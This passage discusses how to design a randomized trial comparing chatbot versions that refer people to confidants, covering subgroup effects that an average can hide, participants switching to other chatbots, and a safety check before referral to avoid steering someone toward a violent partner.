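The researchers would need to report results separately for people who had named someone they could talk to and people who had not. Suppose that in the first group, 65% talk to someone after a brief referral and 55% after a full discussion, while in the second group, 5% do so after a brief referral and 15% after a full discussion. If the groups were the same size, 35% of participants would talk to someone under either design, and the average would not show that the brief referral worked better for the first group and the full discussion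 for the second.

Participants could also switch away from a design they disliked. Someone whose assigned chatbot gave only facts might ask another chatbot the same question, and people often prefer the more agreeable one. Researchers should record this switching but still count participants in the group they were randomly assigned to. A chatbot that referred almost everyone to their families during a laboratory study would do little for those families if most users soon replaced it.

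Safety would also limit the trial. No version should suggest that someone confide in a violent partner for the sake of a fair comparison, so the versions that refer people to others would first have to ask whether contacting the person was safe. The trial would then be testing that question together with the referral. The question might be useful by itself, because someone thinking about whom she can safely tell may remember an aunt she hasn't called for years.
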